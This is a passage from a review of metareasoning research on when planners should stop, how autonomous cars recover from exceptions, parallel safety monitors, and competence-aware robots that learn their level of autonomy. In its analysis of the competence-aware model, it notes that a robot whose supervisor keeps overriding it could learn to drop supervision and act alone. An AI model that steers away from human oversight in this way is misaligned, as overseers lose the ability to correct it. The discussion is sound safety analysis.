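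The example assumes a correct projection, but a smooth fitted curve might not predict the jump. After two steps the record contains only 0.50 and 0.50, so the curve would probably be flat and both rules would stop planning. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) note in *Stop! Planner Time* that real algorithms rarely improve smoothly, and that a path planner's solution can change sharply when it finds a different way round an obstacle. A profile compiled from similar problems could show that such jumps are common, which a curve fitted to one problem can't do.

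### Results against a method proved optimal

The researchers compared the new rules with two versions of Hansen and Zilberstein's method, usually on 50 problems of each kind. On travelling-salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities, the best-point rule lost 1.1% to 1.6% of the highest possible utility. The profile-based method that also looks more than one step ahead lost 1.8% to 3.7%. The versions that look only one step ahead lost much more, 14% to 37% for the new method and 34% to 57% for the profile-based one. The new method also did better on job scheduling and on assigning facilities to locations.

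The largest differences came from a simulated robot planning paths through an office and two coal mines. The table gives average utilities, so higher is better.

| Method | Office | Small mine | Large mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve, best point | 88.4 | 87.9 | 86.7 |
| Fitted curve, one step | 85.6 | 86.7 | 84.6 |
| Profile, looking ahead | 79.1 | 56.0 | 70.8 |
| Profile, one step | 44.1 | 52.9 | 65.8 |

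The path planner improves with diminishing returns, which explains why the one-step rule did nearly as well as the best-point rule here.

A fitted curve beat a method with a proof of optimality. Svegliato and colleagues explain that the proof treats the profile as an exact model of the algorithm, and they give four reasons why it isn't one. Problems differ from one another, and the robot's problems varied a great deal with its starting position. Developers compile the profile from the problems they expect rather than the ones the system will meet. They lose detail by sorting quality and time into a small number of bins. The profile also reflects the processor and memory conditions at the time they compiled it. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not measure how much each cause contributed.

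### Stopping well and staying safe

The researchers also ran the best-point rule on a real robot, an iClebo Kobuki, in a room with boxes between it and its goal. They kept the start and goal fixed and changed only the penalty for planning time. The robot planned for longer and avoided the boxes entirely when the penalty was low, but set off early on a dangerous path between them when it was high.

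A robot that stops planning too early acts on a poor plan, and one that plans for too long may stay in the way of something dangerous. A good stopping rule improves safety by reducing both errors. But the robot took the dangerous path because the rule was working correctly. The rule maximizes the utility function, which penalizes collisions just as it penalizes delay.

Suppose quality in the worked example is the probability of avoiding a collision. Under the best-point rule, the robot then starts moving with a 20% chance of a collision, because one more step of planning would take away 2.9 points of utility and reduce the risk by only two percentage points. A designer who finds that unacceptable could raise $\alpha$, or could forbid the robot to move until the risk falls below a fixed limit. The limit would be a hard constraint like those in Svegliato's work on ethics, and would raise the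 same difficulty, which is that the robot needs something safe to do if planning never brings the risk below the limit.

The rule also depends on a correct estimate of the collision risk, which depends on the map. If a box is missing from the map, more planning won't reveal it. The method assumes, too, that the system has an accurate model of how the penalty for delay will grow, but a car with a truck backing towards it may be unable to predict when the truck will reach it.

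### Learning when to stop

A system that faces many similar problems can also learn from experience when to stop. Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Adaptive Metareasoning for Bounded Rational Agents*, proposed using reinforcement learning for this in 2018, and Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein, in *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms*, developed the idea in 2020. They treat stopping as an MDP. The state is the current quality and time, $(q,t)$, and the two actions are to stop and to continue. The reward for continuing is the change in utility, and the reward for stopping is zero:

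$$R(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} U(q',t') - U(q,t) & \text{if } a = \text{continue,} \\ 0 & \text{if } a = \text{stop.} \end{cases}$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the final solution, apart from a constant, so maximizing them means stopping at the best time. In the worked example, continuing from step 1 brings rewards of $-1.1$, $28.2$ and $-0.9$. A system that has often seen this pattern can learn to accept the small initial loss because a large gain usually follows.

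Nobody has to supply the transition probabilities. In Q-learning, one of the two learning methods in the paper, the system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows each action and corrects it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction.

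The paper proves that the best policy for this MDP stops the algorithm optimally if the next change in quality depends only on the current quality and time. This condition often fails. Two searches may both have reached a quality of 0.50 at step 2 while one is improving fast and the other is stuck, yet the system treats them as the same state. The authors suggest adding information about the algorithm, the problem or the machine to the state. The theorem also applies only to the best policy, which the system may not learn.

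How the system stores its estimates made a large difference. A lookup table keeps a separate estimate for every combination of quality and time. A Fourier basis represents the estimates as a weighted sum of waves, so experience with one combination also changes the estimates for similar ones. The researchers tested each form with two learning methods and compared the four resulting versions with Hansen and Zilberstein's planner on 15 sets of 100 problems. The table gives the range of average utility losses in each domain.

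| Domain | Profile-based planner | Learning with a table | Learning with a Fourier basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman (6 sets) | 9.0–15.3% | 8.6–26.4% | 2.3–6.8% |
| Job scheduling (3 sets) | 2.5–5.5% | 14.4–18.3% | 1.4–2.8% |
| Assigning facilities (3 sets) | 4.3–7.1% | 3.4–4.4% | 0.4–1.2% |
| Simulated robot (3 maps) | 10.6–12.0% | 3.6–6.7% | 2.3–3.4% |

Both Fourier versions beat the planner on all 15 sets. The tabular versions did worse than the planner in 11 of their 12 comparisons on travelling-salesman problems and all six on job scheduling, but they did better in every comparison in the other two domains. These losses can't be compared with those from 2018 because neither paper gives its values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which affect how large a loss the same stopping error produces.

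The learning method doesn't require compiling a profile, but it still needs a lot of experience. Each version trained on 5,000 problems, whereas the planner's profile came from 2,000. But the learner doesn't have to solve its problems to completion, and it can keep learning while in use. When the researchers changed the number of cities, the Fourier versions adapted within 1,000 problems, while the planner would have needed a new profile.

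At the start, the system is equally likely to stop or continue planning, so a robot that learned from scratch while in use would sometimes set off before it had finished planning its path. Svegliato and colleagues say designers could begin with a better policy in safety-critical settings, but they do not test one. Training in simulation first would be the obvious precaution, though it would give up some of the advantage of needing no preparation.

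### Adjusting the planner as it runs

Most planners have settings that affect how fast they find a solution and how good it eventually becomes. A* search, a standard pathfinding method, explores the option $n$ with the lowest $g(n)+h(n)$, where $g$ is the cost so far and $h$ is an estimate of the remaining cost. Its anytime version multiplies $h$ by a weight $w$. A high weight tends to produce a rough solution quickly, and a lower one often gives a better solution later.

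In 2022, Bhatia, Svegliato and colleagues combined the choice of search weight with the decision of when to stop in *Tuning the Hyperparameters of Anytime Planning*. At each step, the system either stops or continues the search with a higher or lower weight. The state now includes details of the search and the problem, such as the number of options waiting to be explored. A neural network learns the value of each action from 15,000 practice problems, which takes a few hours.

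The researchers tested the system on travelling-salesman problems, grid navigation and two kinds of sliding puzzle, with 1,000 new problems of each of the four kinds. When the system could adjust the weight but had to search until the deadline, it matched or beat the best standard way of setting the weight. It did even better on all four when it could also stop early. But the standard methods always ran until the deadline, so the test doesn't show whether the new system stops at better times than the 2018 and 2020 methods.

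A second experiment used RRT*, a motion planner that samples points on a map and connects them into a tree of possible paths. The system learned to sample near the edge of the unexplored area until it found a path, and then around the path to improve it. After 1,000 samples, the average quality was about 0.73, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 for two fixed settings. The experiment did not penalize time used before the deadline, so it is evidence that the system can tune the planner, but not that it can choose when to stop it.

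A system can also save time by simplifying the problem. For example, a satellite that photographs the Earth might treat neighbouring positions as one state and restore the detail only where it matters for the plan. In *Selecting the Partial State Abstractions of MDPs*, Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) used deep reinforcement learning to choose how much detail to keep as the system operates. Their method beat several baselines and a strong hand-designed rule on a standard benchmark.

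### Unknown quality and dangerous places to think

All the stopping methods above assume that the quality of the current solution can be measured at every check. Budd and colleagues at Oxford criticise this assumption, citing the 2022 paper as an example. A path planner can measure the length of its current path, but a planner for an MDP often has only a rough estimate of how good its current policy is, and computing the true value takes time. In their tests, doing so at every check increased planning time by about 50% to 100%, and the system learned to stop almost immediately to avoid the delay.

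Their own method leaves solution quality out of the state and learns to infer progress from features of the planner and the problem, such as the number of states the planner has explored and how often the agent's actions fail. During training, it measures a policy's quality only after planning stops, by simulating the policy. On 1,000 new problems in each of two simulated domains, a treasure hunt and a racetrack, its combined costs of planning and acting were significantly lower than those of systems that estimated quality at every check. It also tunes the planner, an idea taken from Bhatia and colleagues, and it chose faster, rougher settings when planning costs were high.

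The 2024 method still plans once and then acts. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) let the system return to planning while it acts, so it also learns when and where to think. On a racetrack where an obstacle may block the nearer finish line, it makes sense to start with a simple plan, check for the obstacle, and plan the longer route only if the way is blocked. The system planned significantly more when the obstacle was there.

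The second test bears more directly on safety. A simulated robot crosses a radioactive area and receives radiation both while moving and while standing still to plan. In one run it planned briefly at the start, moved to a spot with little radiation, planned for longer there and then paused only once more on the way to its goal. The researchers measured how far each method's total exposure exceeded that of an ideal policy that took no time to compute. The 2024 method, which can plan only at the start, had 2.9 times as much excess exposure as the new one. The controller from *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, which can pause anywhere but looks only one step ahead, had 2.4 times as much.

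This benefit exists because the system minimizes radiation exposure and the robot has an accurate model of where the radiation is. The robot also can't detour to find a safer place to plan, because the component that decides when to plan can't change the planner's route.

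## Handling exceptions, safety concerns and the limits of competence

The stopping rules assume that the planner's model fits the situation. If a car's navigation model contains only intersections and road segments, more planning won't get the car past a garbage truck blocking the lane. Svegliato's other work on metareasoning deals with such gaps. The system monitors itself during its task, and when something goes wrong, it changes what it is doing or calls a person.

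### Recovering from exceptions

Svegliato developed a method for this with researchers at a Nissan laboratory in Silicon Valley and presented it at the 2019 robotics conference IROS. Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, in *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, describe a car that switches between several decision processes. The regular process drives the route on the assumption that nothing is in the way. Exception handlers are decision processes that each deal with one kind of situation the regular process does not cover. The car has three automated ones:

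- The handler for static obstacles, such as a parked car, passes them immediately.
- The handler for dynamic obstacles, such as a garbage truck that stops and goes, passes them with caution.
- The handler for erratic obstacles, such as an animal, waits for them to move.

A further handler transfers control to the driver and covers everything else.

A supervising program chooses which process to run. It is a POMDP whose hidden state includes the current exception, if there is one, so it maintains a belief about what may have gone wrong. The regular process runs for a fixed period, and a handler runs until it finishes. Each then returns a signal, such as that an obstacle still blocks the lane, and the supervisor updates its belief. The car can also wait or edge forward to learn more before committing.

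Suppose a van has stopped ahead. The car assigns a probability of 0.6 to the van being parked and 0.4 to it making deliveries. A delivery van would move within a few seconds with probability 0.6, and the car would wrongly detect movement in a parked van with probability 0.05. If the car waits and detects no movement, the probability that the van is parked rises to $0.57/0.73$, or about 0.78. If it detects movement, that probability falls to about 0.11, which favours the handler for dynamic obstacles.

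The supervisor doesn't need to know how each process works inside. Four profiles summarise a process $p$, based on how long the car has already waited, $w$, and the exception it faces, $e$:

- The transition profile $\tau_p$ gives the probability of each waiting time after the process has run.
- The exception profile $\xi_p$ gives the probability of each exception afterwards, including none.
- The cost profile $\zeta_p$ gives the expected cost of running the process.
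- The indicator profile $\iota_p$ gives the probability of each signal that the process may return.

The supervisor multiplies the first two to predict what will follow:

$$\Pr(w',e' \mid w,e,p) = \tau_p(w' \mid w,e)\;\xi_p(e' \mid w,e).$$

The alternative is a single model of navigation and obstacles, which quickly becomes very large. Each handler's model has 40 states, because it combines five positions of the car with whether the left lane is open, whether the right lane is open and whether the obstacle is blocking. With 30 intersections and three types of obstacle, the combined model has $30 \times 40^3$, or 1.92 million, states. Svegliato and his co-authors say that even the best POMDP solvers can't handle that. The separate navigation model and three handlers' models have 150 states in total, and the supervisor has 16.

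This comparison is not quite fair because the combined model's size comes from representing all three obstacles at once, whereas the supervisor is designed for one exception at a time. A combined model with the same restriction would need only $30 \times (1 + 3 \times 40) = 3{,}630$ states. A better argument for separate processes is that engineers can add a handler without rebuilding the rest of the system. Svegliato and his coauthors leave exceptions that occur together and affect each other to future work.

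### Twelve obstacles on one route

The researchers compared versions of the car on a route with three obstacles of each type and three unrecognised ones that only the driver could handle. An incident is a collision or an endless wait that keeps the car from finishing.

| Handlers available | Incidents | Share of time driven autonomously | Transfers to the driver | Route time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
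| None | 12 | – | – | – |
| Driver only | 0 | 51.4% | 12 | 750.2 s |
| Driver and static | 0 | 60.3% | 9 | 700.0 s |
| Driver, static and dynamic | 0 | 72.0% | 6 | 649.8 s |
| Driver and all three automated handlers | 0 | 84.3% | 3 | 599.5 s |

The driver alone was enough to eliminate all 12 incidents. The automated handlers made the car faster and more independent, but by this measure not safer. They saved time mostly by avoiding transfers of control. Each automated handler replaced three transfers and saved about 50 seconds, or nearly 17 seconds per obstacle. A safe transfer took 8 seconds, apparently in each direction, which would account for 16 of those 17 seconds.

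The final figure of 84.3% also depends on the mix of obstacles. If six of the twelve had been unrecognised, the car would have called the driver six times, and its results would have been close to 72% and 650 seconds.

The researchers also demonstrated the full system on a prototype car on a real road, with a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian. The demonstration shows that the system runs on a real vehicle, but one obstacle of each type is too few to estimate how often it would fail.

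### What the robustness theorem guarantees

The paper also proves that the car is "robust", which it defines to mean that for every exception that may arise in any state, some handler is guaranteed to resolve it. The proof relies on the car's ability to stop. Stopping always avoids a collision in the model, and the car can continue once the obstacle no longer blocks the way.

Neither step always holds on real roads. Another vehicle can hit a car that has stopped on a highway, and some obstacles never move. The paper defines a static obstacle as one that stays stopped permanently, but the proof assumes that even this obstacle eventually clears, so it depends on the handler's model giving the obstacle some chance of moving.

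The theorem covers only the exceptions the designers listed, and it assumes that the car activates the right handler. The car may mistake a stationary pedestrian for a static obstacle, and the handler for static obstacles passes immediately. A guarantee that this handler can deal with parked cars does not protect the pedestrian.

When the car can't identify an obstacle, it hands control to the driver, and the authors assume that the driver can handle any such obstacle. That is a strong assumption, because the driver may not have been paying attention. If the car doesn't detect a problem, it won't hand over control.

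Better perception can prevent some of these situations. *Agent-Aware State Estimation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Parr, Khatri, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) uses the behaviour of other vehicles to infer the state of a traffic light that the car can't detect. According to UMass, in tests on real driving data with simulated obstructions, this was more accurate than existing methods that use only the light itself. The inference depends on other drivers obeying the light.

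### Safety processes that run beside the task

Exception recovery suspends the task while a handler deals with the problem. *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Basich and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a system that runs several safety processes in parallel with the task. Each process makes recommendations about one safety concern the designers specified, and a conflict resolver arbitrates between the recommendations. The system tries to reduce both the severity of its safety concerns and the interference with its task. Svegliato had a workshop version of the idea accepted in 2021.

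A made-up example shows why the resolver matters. A rover has one process that watches for dust storms and another that keeps the battery from getting too cold. Each process rates the severity of its concern under each option from 0 to 10.

| Option | Dust severity | Battery severity | Delay to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 6 | 1 | None |
| Slow down | 3 | 2 | 10 minutes |
| Stop and shelter | 1 | 5 | 60 minutes |

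The dust process ranks stopping first, while the battery process ranks carrying on first. Neither ranks slowing down first, but it has the lowest worst-case severity, at 3. A resolver that received only each process's top-ranked option would not consider it, so it helps if each process rates every option.

The designers also have to decide how much delay to accept for a reduction in severity. If severity always comes first, the rover may stop for every minor concern. If they weigh severity against delay, they need an exchange rate between danger and time, which Svegliato tried to avoid in his work on moral constraints. A resolver that looks for the best compromise always gives the system something to do, which a hard constraint may not, but the compromise may still be dangerous.

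Svegliato and his co-authors applied the method to planetary rover exploration and found it effective in simulation. This is evidence that the design can handle concerns that engineers have modelled. A simulated rover faces only the hazards its programmers included, so the test is weaker evidence about the unexpected scenarios that motivate the paper.

### Learning how much autonomy to use

A robot can also learn from people what it should do alone. Connor Basich, a fellow PhD student in Zilberstein's lab, led this work on competence-aware systems, and Svegliato was a co-author. Basich outlined it as a thesis project in *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy* (2020), citing practical concerns in industry as the motivation. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) introduced the model, and a longer article followed in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.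 CHAI's announcement, *Competence-Aware Systems* (2022), names only Svegliato, who was working there by then.

In the version that the researchers tested, the robot chooses both an action and one of four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the person does | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Carries out or directly controls the action | Leaves the action to the person |
| Verified | Approves or refuses beforehand | Acts if the person approves, otherwise stays where it is |
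| Supervised | Watches and can override | Acts unless the person takes over |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | Acts |

The robot keeps an estimate $\lambda$ of how likely each response is in each situation and combines it with its model of the task. Let $T(s,a,s')$ be the probability that the robot's own action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$, and $H(s,a,s')$ the probability that a person who takes control leads it there. The combined model is then

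$$\bar{T}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} H(s,a,s') & \text{no autonomy,} \\ \lambda(\text{approve})\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda(\text{refuse})\,[s'=s] & \text{verified,} \\ \lambda(\text{no signal})\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda(\text{override})\,H(s,a,s') & \text{supervised,} \\ T(s,a,s') & \text{unsupervised,} \end{cases}$$

where $[s'=s]$ is 1 if the robot stays where it is and 0 otherwise. The total cost includes the cost of the action, the cost of using that level of autonomy and the cost to the person. The robot's competence for an action is the level with the lowest expected total cost, given perfect knowledge of how the person responds:

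$$\chi(s,a) = \arg\min_{l}\; Q\big(s,(a,l);\lambda^{H}\big),$$

where $Q$ is the expected cost and $\lambda^{H}$ describes the person's true responses. The robot doesn't know $\lambda^{H}$, so it updates its estimate after each response and plans again.

Designers can also restrict which levels the robot may use for each action in each state. These limits work like the moral constraints in Svegliato's other work and can express legal or ethical requirements.

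The limits matter for safety because, in the equation for $\bar{T}$, the person's responses affect only the two middle levels. If a supervisor keeps overriding the robot, supervision looks worse to the robot, but working without supervision looks no worse than before. Either a limit on the robot's autonomy or a large penalty for acting alone has to stop it from dropping the supervisor. The 2020 paper also restricts the robot's exploration, so it can't freely try any level.

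Basich and his co-authors proved that, under certain assumptions, the robot eventually uses the best level of autonomy in every state. One assumption is that the person's pattern of responses does not change. Real supervisors may relax as they come to trust a robot, and under supervised autonomy an inattentive supervisor and a satisfied one both give no response. The proof also concerns behavior in the limit, so it doesn't establish how many mistakes the robot will make while it learns. The researchers tested the approach on robot delivery and self-driving problems and found benefits in both.

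### Finding what the model leaves out

A robot can learn the best level of autonomy for its model and still depend heavily on people, because the model may omit factors that people consider. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, give the example of a campus delivery robot that judges crosswalks only by the number of vehicles nearby. Its supervisor may also consider visibility, weather and time of day, which makes the supervisor's answers look inconsistent to the robot.

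The method uses this inconsistency to find features missing from the robot's model. It assumes that a person gives the same answer in the same situation with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, for some small $\varepsilon$. The robot flags a state if, for some action, no response has a predicted probability above $1-\delta$, where the designer chooses a $\delta$ larger than $\varepsilon$. It then searches sensor information not yet in its model for a feature that separates the answers, and adds that feature to the model.

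In the paper's example, a person approves half of a robot's requests to open closed doors. Once the robot considers door size, it finds that the person approves every light door and refuses every heavy one. Suppose that asking costs 2, opening a door costs the robot 1, and having a person open it costs 8. A robot that can't tell the doors apart should always ask, at an average cost of $2 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 8 = 6.5$. A robot that can tell them apart asks only at light doors, at a cost of 3, and leaves heavy ones to the person, at a cost of 8. If the two kinds are equally common, the average falls to 5.5. If the designers then let the robot open light doors without asking, the average falls to 4.5.

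In a simulated delivery task, the robot correctly identified the missing features that the human authority used. It predicted that person's feedback better and had lower costs than a robot with a fixed model. According to UMass, a 2021 version by Basich, Svegliato and others does this without extra work for the person.

However, the robot can only find features that its sensors provide. If a supervisor refuses a crossing after hearing a siren and the robot has no microphone, the supervisor's answers will still look random. Two supervisors with different standards would also give inconsistent feedback, and the robot might attribute their disagreement to an irrelevant feature that happened to fit the data.

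### What people need to know in advance

These methods require designers to supply different kinds of knowledge. For exception recovery, designers have to know the types of exception, how each usually behaves and how well each handler works on it. For the parallel safety processes, they have to name the safety concerns and rate them on a common scale, so that the resolver can compare, for example, a dust storm with a cold battery.

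Competence-aware systems rely on a person who can tell what the robot is able to do safely, rather than on a list of everything that can go wrong. Basich and colleagues stress that competence is a property of the person and robot together, because it depends partly on how capable the person thinks the robot is. A capable robot will keep asking for help if its supervisors are too cautious, and it will learn to act alone where it shouldn't if they are too trusting.

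People seem willing to provide this kind of help. Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein (2021) surveyed users about the unintended side effects of robot vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars, with 183 respondents for each. Users said they would give feedback to reduce side effects and would tolerate those that did not threaten safety. Their answers don't establish that they would supervise a robot carefully for months, which is much harder than answering a survey.

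Later work by Basich and others reduces the dependence on both designers and supervisors. In a 2022 paper by Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, a robot learns before deployment where its perception tends to make errors. Once deployed, it learns which of those errors cause its tasks to fail and plans paths that avoid them. Nobody has to list the sources of failure or collect failure statistics for each location. In simulation, the method did better than one based on how often failures had occurred. The researchers also tested it on real robots among obstacles and terrain that were hard to perceive. In the same year, Basich, Peterson and Zilberstein developed a planning model that lets robots prepare for periods when they lose sensor information. Svegliato was not an author of either paper.

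Other groups also use metareasoning to deal with failures. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) lists handling exceptional situations in autonomous driving among the uses of metareasoning in robotics. In *Using Metareasoning on a Mobile Ground Robot to Recover from Path Planning Failures*, a University of Maryland project funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, metareasoning reduced the frequency of failures and the time the robot needed to complete its mission.
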